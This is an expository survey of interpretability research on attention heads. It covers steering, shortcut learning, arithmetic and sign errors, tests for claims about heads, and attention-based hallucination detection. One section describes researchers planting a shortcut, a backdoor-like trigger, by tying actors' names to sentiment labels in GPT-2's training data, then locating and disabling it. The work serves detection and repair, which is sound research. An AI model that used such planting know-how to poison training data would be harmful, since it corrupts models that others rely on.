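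One candidate is the size of the wrong token's lead, which neither measurement captures. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) show how much this lead can matter when a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. In Llama-3.3-70B, removing a single direction from the residual stream reversed 13 of 14 such errors in integration by parts. The same intervention reversed almost none in Phi-4, although they had located the source of the sign equally well. About 15 layers contributed to the sign in Phi-4, and the wrong sign's median lead was 17.8 logits. Whether a repair works is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers have found the components that caused the error.

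### Indirect effects and nearly identical prompts

Like direct logit attribution, these scores miss indirect effects, such as a mistake in the earlier layers that help L30H0 find the right function name. Later components may also undo what an earlier one wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes such erasure in a four-layer model and recommends supplementing direct logit attribution with activation patching and with prompts that have different correct answers.

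Indirect effects are clearly large in at least one of the models. Amplifying ten heads chosen by RASTEER raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. When the researchers also amplified five heads that had proved important at earlier positions in the patching experiments, accuracy fell to 4%, and with ten such heads it was close to zero. These heads cannot affect the answer directly from those positions, so they must have changed what later components received. RASTEER's own heads may also work partly through indirect effects, because the method amplifies them at every position. Its success therefore does not cleanly confirm that the model adds up independent predictions.

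The prompts also limit what the results show. The test prompts differ from the training prompts only in their numbers, so 150 correct answers on one sub-task are closer to one observation than to 150. The templates also contain no parentheses that have already been closed, so the right answer always equals the number of opening parentheses. That number rises with the length of the line, so a head could score perfectly by tracking length. Miller and colleagues' more varied prompts make this unlikely for L30H0, but nobody seems to have checked the other amplified heads on such prompts. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may have exaggerated how well RASTEER works. Code with closed parentheses, lists and strings would be a much harder test of steering. HumanEval includes such code but doesn't isolate parenthesis errors.

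Steering models has worked less well on less uniform tasks. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports steering the attention heads whose outputs best separated correct from incorrect reasoning. In the most successful of the main settings, steering improved 5 of 256 answers, and one method also made 4 others worse. Steering randomly chosen heads did not consistently help either. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier could detect hazards from a model's internal activations almost perfectly, but the best of four correction methods failed to correct 76% of the hazards the model had missed.

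## Heads that judge a film review by an actor's name

Amplifying heads in the code models fixed errors but didn't establish what had caused them. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) knew the cause because they created it. They trained GPT-2 on data that paired certain actors' names with positive or negative film reviews, then looked for the attention heads that used the names.

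### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data without being a good reason for it. A model that relies on one is following a faulty heuristic, because its answers become unreliable when the feature no longer predicts the label.

Classifiers also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Google Research's *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives the example of a film review containing "7 out of 10". The rating alone can produce a positive prediction, even after someone has rewritten the rest of the review to be negative. Toxicity detectors tend to treat words for social identities as signs of toxicity. To test methods that score how much each input word matters, the Google researchers planted a pair of tokens as a shortcut in the data for a sentiment classifier based on BERT, an older language model, so that they knew which words a good method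 should find.

Eshuijs and colleagues studied what happens to a shortcut inside the model. Actors' names suit this purpose because reviews already mention actors, and swapping one name for another doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. In one setting, the planted pattern covered only 72 of 24,862 reviews, or about 0.3%. GPT-2's accuracy fell when a name pointed to the wrong label.

### From the name to the label

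To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching. It replaces a head's output with that head's output on another input and lets the change affect only a chosen destination, such as the final logits. If the two inputs differ only in the actor's name and the replacement changes the label score, the head's output must depend on the name.

The search found heads L11H2, L10H10 and L10H6. They are in the same two layers as the copy suppressors L10H7 and L11H10, but they attend to the actors' names and push the model towards a label. Unlike the heads that attend to irrelevant sentences, they attend to words that training had made relevant.

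Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that these heads favour a label before the model has processed the complete review. This happens even though the heads are in the last two of 12 layers, because of how GPT-2 processes text. The invented review "Morgan Freeman does his best, but the film is dull and far too long" would be an example if training had tied Freeman's name to positive reviews.

GPT-2 attends only backwards, so the vector at "Freeman" cannot contain information about the later words "dull" and "long" at any layer. At the last position, the heads in layers 10 and 11 read that vector and write a push towards "positive" into the residual stream. The information behind this push therefore comes only from the text up to and including the actor's name.

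The rest of the review still has some influence, because the head's query comes from the last position, which can draw on every word. Text after the name can therefore raise or lower the attention the name receives, but it cannot change what the name contributes at a given attention weight.

### Tracing the push back to words

Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), the method that Eshuijs and colleagues built on these findings, traces such early decisions back to the input tokens. Since a head's output is a sum over positions, one can split the push of each head that patching has identified into one share per token:

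share(j) = a(N, j) × (x(j) W_V W_O) · (u(positive) − u(negative))

Here N is the last position, a(N, j) is the head's attention from there to token j, and u(positive) and u(negative) are the directions the model uses to score the two labels. A positive share favours the label "positive". Adding the shares over all tokens gives the head's total direct effect on the choice between the labels, ignoring the final normalization. One can also add the shares over several heads. A word that gets a large share in many reviews is a candidate shortcut.

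The table applies this to one head and the review above, with invented numbers.

| Token | Attention | Push at a weight of 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Freeman" | 0.60 | +5 | +3.0 |
| "dull" | 0.10 | −4 | −0.4 |
| "long" | 0.05 | −2 | −0.1 |
| All others | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +2.5 |

An attention map would also have highlighted "Freeman" here, but it would highlight the name even if the head were using it as an attention sink. In that case, the share would be close to zero.

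This kind of attribution can credit the wrong token, because it credits each token with everything in the vector at its position, which may include information from earlier words. In "the brilliant Morgan Freeman", part of the share assigned to "Freeman" could come from "brilliant". The method also misses a shortcut that reaches the prediction through MLPs or through heads that the patching didn't select.

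Eshuijs and colleagues report that HTA detects shortcuts effectively and that switching off the heads it identifies reduces the shortcuts' influence. The invented review shows why this repair also needs testing on ordinary reviews. Suppose the rest of the model puts "negative" ahead by 1.5 logits, but the head's contribution puts "positive" ahead by 1.0, giving it a probability of 73%. Switching off the head lowers that probability to 18%, so the model correctly answers "negative".

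But the head also carried some sound evidence from "dull" and "long". If it could not attend to "Freeman", the softmax would divide that 60% among the other tokens, and the head would favour "negative" by 1.25. The probability of "positive" would then fall to 6%. The same head could be useful in reviews without a planted name, and blocking only its attention to the name would preserve that use, while switching off the whole head would not.

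Because researchers planted the shortcut, they know which word triggers it and can check whether an attribution method finds that word. Shortcuts from ordinary training may not depend on so few heads, though. A name deliberately tied to one label is an unusually simple rule, so the way a model learns it may be unusually simple too.

### A natural shortcut spread over many heads

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a shortcut that nobody planted on purpose. It studies Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses between options instead of writing text. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a sentence describing when it applies. Laya puts a marker token in front of each option and takes the option's score from that token.

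Each option's description is supposed to state the rule. To test whether Laya follows that rule, the researchers moved each name to another option's description in 951 synthetic questions. The released model chose the option with the right name 52.7% of the time and the one with the right description only 29.8%. A version trained further on ordinary questions, in which names and descriptions agreed, chose the option with the right name 58.8% of the time. When the names haven't been moved, they are usually enough to answer correctly, since deleting every description lowered this version's accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points.

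Khan and colleagues then blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 in the further-trained model. On a sample of 320 questions, this reduced how often the model followed the misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention to the question or to the other options had little effect.

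Patching gives a similar location. Restoring the vectors at the name tokens to their pre-swap values repaired 93% of the damage at layer 12 but only 17% at layer 20 (on the question types the researchers had used to choose components). Restoring the vectors at the markers repaired 4% at layer 12 and 90% at layer 16. The name's influence therefore moves to the marker in the middle of the network. Laya is an encoder, in which words can also attend to later words, so this isn't an early decision in the sense of the film review.

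The route runs through few layers but many heads. Replacing the output of any one of the model's 448 heads with an average lowered the shortcut rate by at most 8.8 points. The ten strongest heads supplied 29% of the total effect of all the heads that favoured the name. The table shows the effect of removing more heads at once. The researchers ranked the heads on two types of question and tested for the shortcut on two others.

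| Intervention | Follows the misplaced name | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top 10 heads removed | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 20 heads removed | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Top 40 heads removed | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 heads removed | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| 80 random heads removed | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| Markers cannot attend to names, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

Removing 80 heads weakened the shortcut less than blocking one kind of attention in four layers, and it ruined the model's ordinary performance. The heads that read names evidently have other functions too. This is strong evidence that this model doesn't have a handful of replaceable "name heads", although a different way of choosing sets of heads might find a better combination.

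Attention to the names was also a poor predictor of which heads mattered. One head in layer 16 gave the names 74.8% of its attention, but across all heads, the correlation between attention to the name and the effect of removing the head was 0.01.

Training can suppress the shortcut without removing it. Khan and colleagues trained another version on extra questions with altered names, and it followed the misplaced name only 10.9% of the time. Seeing names attached to the wrong descriptions helped, whereas replacing names with neutral strings such as letters left the rate at 51.6%. When the researchers took models trained with altered names and stopped their markers from reading the descriptions, the shortcut returned at 56% to 58%. These models could still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

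The training also generalized only partly to new question types. A similar model trained on only two of the four types followed the misplaced name in 27.3% of questions of the other two types, compared with 9.2% for the types it was trained on.

Khan and colleagues wrote down their predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong. They had expected the model to read names in the first third of the network and fewer heads to be involved. Their results cover one architecture and synthetic questions that other language models wrote and labelled, so they show that a natural shortcut can be widely spread, but not that most are.

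### Shortcuts from pre-training

Another case that occurs naturally is the word associations that lead language models to ignore a "not". Restricting attention in late layers improved Llama-3.1-8B's answers to negated prompts, and it also helped the other five open models that Zhou and colleagues tested, by 8 to 21 percentage points. In the layers where this worked best, accuracy on ordinary prompts was already close to normal, so the restriction lowered it only slightly.

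The shortcut seems to form early. In saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply and later partly recovered. Pythia's accuracy on the sentences about Mary and John followed a similar course. Zhou and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the shortcut heads developed at that stage, but they measured only accuracy at the checkpoints and did not examine the heads. They call the components "shortcut attention heads", but they switched off the attention of whole layers, so their experiments don't show how many heads are responsible. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful attention was around layer 17.

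A few heads can be the most important ones for a shortcut and still account for little of it. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and traced gender bias in how it classified people's occupations to four heads, 1% of the total. Most of the effect came from a single head in the final layer. Removing all four heads lowered the bias score by only 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose slightly from 64.30% to 64.72%.

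### When nobody knows the cause

It can also be hard to tell what the heads respond to when the shortcut is a natural one. Alam (2026) examined a method for finding "bias heads" in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* The models were asked questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counted as unfair if the model chose a group and fair if it declined or hedged. The method scores each head on unfair and fair answers separately, then removes heads that score highly only on the unfair ones.

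Removing the sets of heads that Alam selected this way did not reduce the share of unfair answers. Removing one set of ten from Qwen changed one unfair answer to a fair one and one fair answer to an unfair one. The test could detect an effect of this size, because removing heads that scored highly only on fair answers did disrupt the models' tendency to decline. Alam used 60 questions to choose the heads, far fewer than the 2,516 in the original work, so a larger sample might identify better ones.

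The heads' scores depended much more on the wording of the prompt than on the length of the answer. Wording explained 64% of the variation across four kinds of prompt, while length explained only 1% among answers that Alam had told the model to keep to one short sentence. Length had at first seemed to explain the scores because, in Qwen, a ranking of heads by response length, which ignored fairness, had a correlation of −0.95 with the bias ranking.

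Removing a set of heads from Llama made 31% of the model's output impossible to classify. The rate of unfair answers appeared to fall by 12.7 percentage points, but Alam excluded this result because the removal had broken the model rather than made it fairer.

Even the experiment with short answers could not separate bias from vocabulary. In 59 of the 60 answers, the fairness label matched whether the answer named a social group, partly because choosing a group means naming it, so the heads might respond to the unfair choice or just to words like "men". With planted names, researchers can separate the two possibilities by putting a "good" actor's name into a negative review.

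## Whether single heads are to blame for errors in arithmetic and reasoning

Researchers cannot check their explanations of errors in arithmetic and long calculations against a known cause, as they can with the planted film-review shortcut. Recent studies of these errors disagree about how much single heads matter. One traces an error to the even-numbered heads of one layer, another finds that removing one head can correct a step in a calculation, and a third finds that no single head makes much difference.

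### Even-numbered heads and the number 9.11

Some language models rank 9.11 above 9.8, possibly because they represent numbers digit by digit instead of by value, so the 11 after the point counts for more than the 8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied this mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes it only in some prompt formats. The model answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" incorrectly in all 1,000 runs when the question stood between "Q:" and "A:", and in 95% of runs in the official chat format. It was never wrong when only "Answer:" followed the question.

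Sandoval then patched activations from the working format into the failing one. Replacing a layer's whole output produced gibberish. Replacing only the attention output of layer 10 corrected the answer in all 1,000 runs, while doing so in layer 9 or 11 did not. The reverse patch caused the error every time.

More surprisingly, Sandoval reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 were enough for the repair and that seven never were. Odd-numbered heads did not help, even when he patched all 16. He concludes that transformers may organise computation by whether a head's number is even or odd.

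This is very hard to believe, because head numbers are only labels. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping the weights of heads 0 and 1 would leave the model's text the same. (In Llama 3.1 8B, each group of four neighbouring heads shares keys and values, but even and odd heads can still be swapped within a group.) Nothing in training therefore favours even-numbered heads. If 16 of the 32 heads did compare numbers, the chance of them all being even or all being odd would be about 1 in 300 million.

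A fault in the code that separates the heads seems more likely than a hidden principle of organisation. This could be tested by swapping each even head in layer 10 with its odd neighbour, which wouldn't change what the model computes, and repeating the experiment. The effect would come from the heads themselves if the odd-numbered ones now repaired the answer, and from the code if the even-numbered ones still did.

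The paper also contradicts itself. A chart shows each even head correcting the error alone, while a table gives single heads a success rate of 0%. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads. The appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one the model answers correctly. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from 16, so testing each 50 times, as the paper describes, would take 643,500 runs, but the conclusion mentions 3,000 trials.

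Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. Repeating a prompt then gives the same answer, apart from rare numerical differences, so 1,000 identical results are little more evidence than one. It is also unclear how the chat format could fail in 95% of runs at this setting. In a comparison of several models, Sandoval reports error rates such as 95% and 85% from ten runs each, but if each run is either right or wrong, ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

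Temperature 0 also explains why a threshold can look sharp. Sandoval found that the repair failed until he had replaced 60% of the attention pattern, and took this as a sign that the model switches between separate modes of computation. But suppose the lead of "9.8" over "9.11" changes smoothly with the share replaced, α:

lead = −3 + 5α

These numbers are invented. The lead crosses zero at α = 0.6, so the model is always wrong at α = 0.59 and always right at α = 0.61, although nothing inside it has switched.

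Sandoval explains the threshold of eight heads with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features a person can try to interpret. By his account, a correct comparison needs five features, each even head contributes to two or three of them, and it takes eight heads to be sure of activating all five. This does not work as stated, because if eight heads activate five features between them, choosing one head for each feature would take at most five heads. The account could work if each feature needed several heads at once, but that would be a different explanation.

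There is little evidence that the patch works beyond the original question. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and in the "Q:" and "A:" format the model was wrong about two of them, 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11. The patch corrected only the first. The paper counts four of the five pairs as successes, apparently including three that the model had answered correctly without the patch.

The result for layer 10 as a whole is more plausible, since patching worked in both directions and failed in the neighbouring layers. It suggests that information about the format affects the answer through attention in that layer, at least for this question. The claim about even heads should not count as a finding unless it passes the swap test and holds for many more pairs.

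### Removing one head in the middle of a calculation

Models make more mistakes in long calculations partly because there are more steps to get wrong. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps correctly 36% of the time. But the errors in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* were concentrated in certain kinds of step. In a puzzle that lists 50 actions by named people, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name.

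The researchers could therefore examine the tokens at which calculations first went wrong. They studied four models on seven tasks, including multiplication, counting objects and working through code. Their most detailed account is of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the puzzle. They separated heads that write the answer from heads that process information earlier.

To find the answer-writing heads, they used the logit lens on the residual stream just after a layer's attention heads had added their outputs:

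answer-writing score = (p with head − p without head) / p with head

Here p is the probability that the logit lens gives to the token the model goes on to write. If subtracting a head's output lowers p from 10% to 2%, the head's score is 0.8. The strongest heads scored about 0.8, and most of them were in layers 20 to 26 of 28.

Six of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same for right and wrong predictions. When the outputs of two of these heads were projected onto the vocabulary at positions where the model made an error, the wrong token had an average rank of 2.47 and the right token 4.33. The same heads therefore promote both answers, so switching them off would weaken the right answer too.

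Processing heads affect the answer indirectly, so the researchers looked for them by setting one head's output to zero at every position in the text. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how far the probability of its original prediction fell. About ten heads in layers 0 and 3 were essential to both right and wrong predictions. The other heads that mattered for right predictions were almost entirely different from those that mattered for wrong ones.

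At positions where the model had made an error, removing any one of four heads (L0H0, L0H1, L0H7 or L13H14) raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. The researchers conclude that the model contains the correct reasoning but "erroneous processing heads" suppress it. In support of this, after removing a head had corrected the error, 14 of the 15 most important processing heads were the same as for predictions that had been right from the start.

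However, three of the four heads are in the first layer, where a head has access only to the tokens and their positions. Such a head can hardly contain a faulty line of reasoning, though it may pass on information that misleads later layers. The researchers also chose the heads whose removal most reduced the wrong token's probability. If the right token is the runner-up, its probability will then rise, just as "Naples" rose when "Rome" fell. Some of the agreement between the two measurements therefore results from how the heads were chosen.

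Random disturbance is an unlikely explanation, though, because it should also damage correct answers. On new puzzle and multiplication samples, removing one of these heads corrected many errors and left most correct predictions unchanged.

The researchers' program applies this during a calculation. It steps in when the model's next-token probabilities are spread out enough to suggest uncertainty. A small language model then ranks 8 to 10 candidate heads for the current text, and the program removes each of the top three in turn and takes a majority vote on the next token. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks, including results for a version that is given the exact locations of the errors.

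| Model | Unmodified | Program detects errors | Error positions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-Instruct | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The automatic version gained 1.6 to 6.8 percentage points, comparable to RASTEER's average gain of about 5 points in arithmetic. Knowing the error locations helped considerably, but Qwen2.5 still failed almost 39% of the problems. Llama 3 solved no multiplication problems under any of the three conditions. Removing a head that interferes with the right answer may not help if the model cannot do the task at all.

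The best head to remove also depended on the text. For Qwen2.5, removing the head that the small model chose corrected the error 79.6% of the time on the kinds of task the small model was trained on, but only 53.4% of the time on two new kinds. This is good evidence that removing one head can correct a particular step, but much weaker evidence that the head is defective, since it may be harmless or useful at the next step.

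### A wrong sign written by many layers

One wrong sign can also make a calculation wrong. Agarwal and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen-2.5-72B had to find the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a number computed from products of the entries. The method alternately adds and subtracts four terms. The model worked out every product correctly but wrote a minus instead of a plus before the third term. This turned −120 into +120, and the model answered 323 instead of 83.

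Agarwal and colleagues collected such errors from five models and replayed each solution up to the token before the wrong sign. They measured the wrong sign's lead, its logit minus that of the right sign. This lead was usually largest in the last quarter of the network. The same was true of most correct signs, so a late decision does not by itself indicate an error.

In Qwen, direct logit attribution ranked head L77H44 first. The head added 0.36 logits to the wrong sign's lead on the 59 determinant errors used for the ranking. On 147 other errors, where the wrong sign led by an average of 5.19 logits, ablating the head lowered the lead by 0.17 and corrected none of the errors. Removing the push towards minus from a selected set of MLP layers lowered the lead by 2.52, so the head's effect was less than 7% of the effect of those layers.

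The table shows how much the lead changed on determinant errors in each model. The researchers used earlier examples to select the MLP layers and compared them with 40 random sets of five layers.

| Model | Strongest single head | Strongest single MLP layer | Selected MLP layers together | Random sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
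| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |

The figure for Phi-4's head comes from the earlier examples, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. In Llama and Qwen, several MLP layers together clearly have a much larger effect than any single layer or head. In Phi-4, removing random layers had a larger effect than removing the selected ones, so its figures don't show that any particular component is responsible.

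Comparing one head with several whole layers favours the layers, but for Qwen, Agarwal and colleagues also removed all the attention in layer 77, and this corrected none of the 147 errors. However, they removed attention only at the position just before the sign, and tested single heads only in late layers. An earlier head could have lost track of which term came next and passed the mistake on to the MLPs. The results are strong evidence against a single late head writing the wrong sign, but they do not rule out attention as a cause. The same problem applies to the MLPs that accounted for half of the error in the California Attack.

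Direct logit attribution both overstated and understated the importance of heads. Phi-4's L36H33 added 2.89 logits to the wrong sign's lead, more than any MLP layer did, yet removing it made no lasting difference. In Gemma, a group of heads in layer 60 had almost no direct effect on the sign, but removing them together lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.80 logits on new errors in integration by parts. These heads must have affected the sign through later MLPs.

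### Why finding the source may not provide a repair

The same layers contribute to both right and wrong signs. In Qwen, the MLPs in layers 75 and 78 favour a minus whichever sign the model goes on to write, while layer 77 often counteracts them when the model writes a plus. In Llama, layer 79 strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. Neither behaviour is a fault in itself, since the fixed preference for a minus helps when a minus is correct, and the strengthening helps when the sign already ahead is correct.

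Agarwal and colleagues showed the consequence by steering the models away from minus signs. They found a direction in the residual stream that separates minus from plus, called it d, and changed the MLP outputs at selected layers:

new output = old output − α × (old output · d) × d

At α = 1, this removes the output's component along d. At α = 3, it reverses the component and doubles its size. With this setting, Qwen corrected 11 of 39 wrong minus signs in determinants but changed 66 of 159 correct ones to a plus. Llama no longer produced 131 of its 138 correct minus signs but kept all 72 correct plus signs. The direction represents "minus" rather than "wrong", so steering along it changes correct minus signs as well as mistaken ones.

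A repair would need to act on something that differs between right and wrong calculations. The researchers looked for such a difference by replacing a layer's output in a failing run with its average output from correct runs. This corrected almost nothing because, they explain, the layers with a fixed preference produce much the same output in both cases. The information that should have led the model to write a plus probably has to be restored earlier.

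Duplication and self-repair make the errors harder to correct. Removing all the selected heads in Qwen changed only 24 of the 147 wrong signs, because it cut the wrong sign's average lead of 5.19 logits by only about half. In Phi-4, a stronger intervention lowered the lead by an average of 6.70 logits but corrected no errors, because the wrong sign had been ahead by 19.5.

Agarwal and colleagues predicted this resistance in Phi-4 before they examined the new cases, so their explanation is more convincing than one invented after a failed repair.

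The minus preference may come from how people write mathematics, since negative numbers carry a sign and positive ones usually do not. Agarwal and colleagues found that layer 78 already favoured a minus in the version of Qwen not yet trained as a chat assistant. They did not measure how often each sign appears in the training text, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

### Four tests for a claim about a head

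*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* sets out four tests for claims such as that a certain head signals a model to add two numbers. It applies them to heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

| Property | What the researcher does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Removes the head and compares the damage on one kind of problem with the damage on others | The model relies on the head for that kind of problem |
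| Decodable | Trains a simple classifier to recognise the kind of problem from the head's output | The information is there, whether or not the model uses it |
| Reversible | Removes the head, then restores its original output at some positions in the same prompt | Where in the text the model needs the head |
| Transferable | Puts the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt | The output can carry the operation into a new prompt |

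The transfer test is the hardest to pass, and its results are the easiest to misread. Moving a head's output from the addition prompt into the other prompt may make the addition prompt's answer more likely just because the output contains that answer, or because the two prompts are similar. The study therefore includes control patches between prompts that require the same operation and between prompts that have the same answer. A head passes only if patches that change the operation have a larger effect than these controls and change which answer ranks first.

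The clock-time problems in Qwen show how a promising head can fail. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on these problems, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. A classifier could read information about the task from the heads. Restoring the leading head, L0H0, at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it where the model writes the answer repaired only 6%.

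L0H0 evidently carries something about the source prompt in general, although the results so far made it look like a head that signals which operation to perform. Patching its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, but a control patch between prompts with the same operation raised the corresponding score by 1.338. Without the control, the rise of 1.209 could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the head carried "addition".

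Eight of the heads and sets of heads listed in the main results passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth. Some behaved like L0H0, while others had almost no effect in the new prompt. For instance, restoring Llama's L0H5 repaired all the damage on problems about digits, but moving its output to another prompt changed the relevant score by only 0.001.

A head can fail the transfer test and still be useful. Its output may make sense only in combination with what other heads write, or several components may represent the operation jointly. The test might also miss an operation that is present. In one check, a direction already known to represent a task raised Qwen's success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The head experiments also tried to override explicit instructions, so some of their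 failures could come from the method.

In one of three training runs, a small transformer trained to check the method developed a compact signal for addition or subtraction. Changing that signal raised the rate at which the model gave the other operation's answer from 4% to 94%, while the most effective random change of the same size raised it to 33%. The method can therefore detect such a signal when it exists in this form, but this signal was in the residual stream of a toy model, not in an attention head of a large one.

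The complete transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 prompts for each type. The results show that the first three properties do not guarantee the fourth, but they are too limited to conclude that attention heads never carry an operation from one prompt to another.

The same distinctions apply to the three studies of errors. Qwen's L77H44 fails the first test, because removing it hardly changes the wrong sign's lead. The processing heads in long calculations do affect the wrong answers, but removing them does not show what information they carry. Sandoval moved activations between formats, but both prompts asked the same question, so the patch may have transferred the answer "9.8" rather than the ability to compare numbers. Patching from a working-format prompt that asks which number is smaller would help distinguish these two possibilities.

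### A sign of hallucination spread over many heads

Attention can also help to predict that an answer is wrong without showing which head caused the error. For this purpose, van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how concentrated each head's attention was while the model wrote its answer. The measure is the KL divergence from attention spread equally over all T available tokens:

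divergence = log T − H

H is the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when the weights are spread out and zero when one token has all the weight. With 100 tokens, the divergence is 0 when the weights are equal and 4.6 when one token has all the weight. A head that gives 95% of its attention to a sink and spreads the rest evenly scores 4.2, so a high divergence does not indicate how much a head contributes.

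Van Dijk averaged each head's divergence over the answer and trained a simple classifier to predict from these averages whether the answer was correct. He tested 3- to 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on four sets of questions. Given a correct and an incorrect answer picked at random, the classifier scored the correct one higher about 90% of the time on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 78% to 80% of the time on HotpotQA. Guessing would achieve 50%.

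The classifier did not depend on any small group of heads for these predictions. On general-knowledge questions with Llama, it scored 85.8% with measurements from all the heads and 87.2% after van Dijk removed those from the 50 heads it had relied on most. He did not change the model itself. The remaining heads evidently supplied much the same information.

The classifier also chose different heads for different questions, and no head appeared in all four sets. This may be partly because its training method favours using few heads. When several heads carry nearly the same signal, such a method tends to keep one and drop the others, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

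Van Dijk also reports that no head was shared by all three model families. He counted a head as shared if it had the same layer and number in each model, but L12H5 in Llama has no particular relation to L12H5 in Mistral. Because he didn't match heads by what they do, this result is weak evidence about whether the families have similar heads. The experiment in which he removed 50 heads is much better evidence that the signal is spread out.

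The classifier put the correct answer first 77% of the time using only attention over the prompt, before the model began to answer, and 87% of the time using attention over the answer. Difficult or unfamiliar questions may therefore produce both unusual attention and wrong answers. Van Dijk did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers, so his results do not show that any of these heads cause hallucinations.
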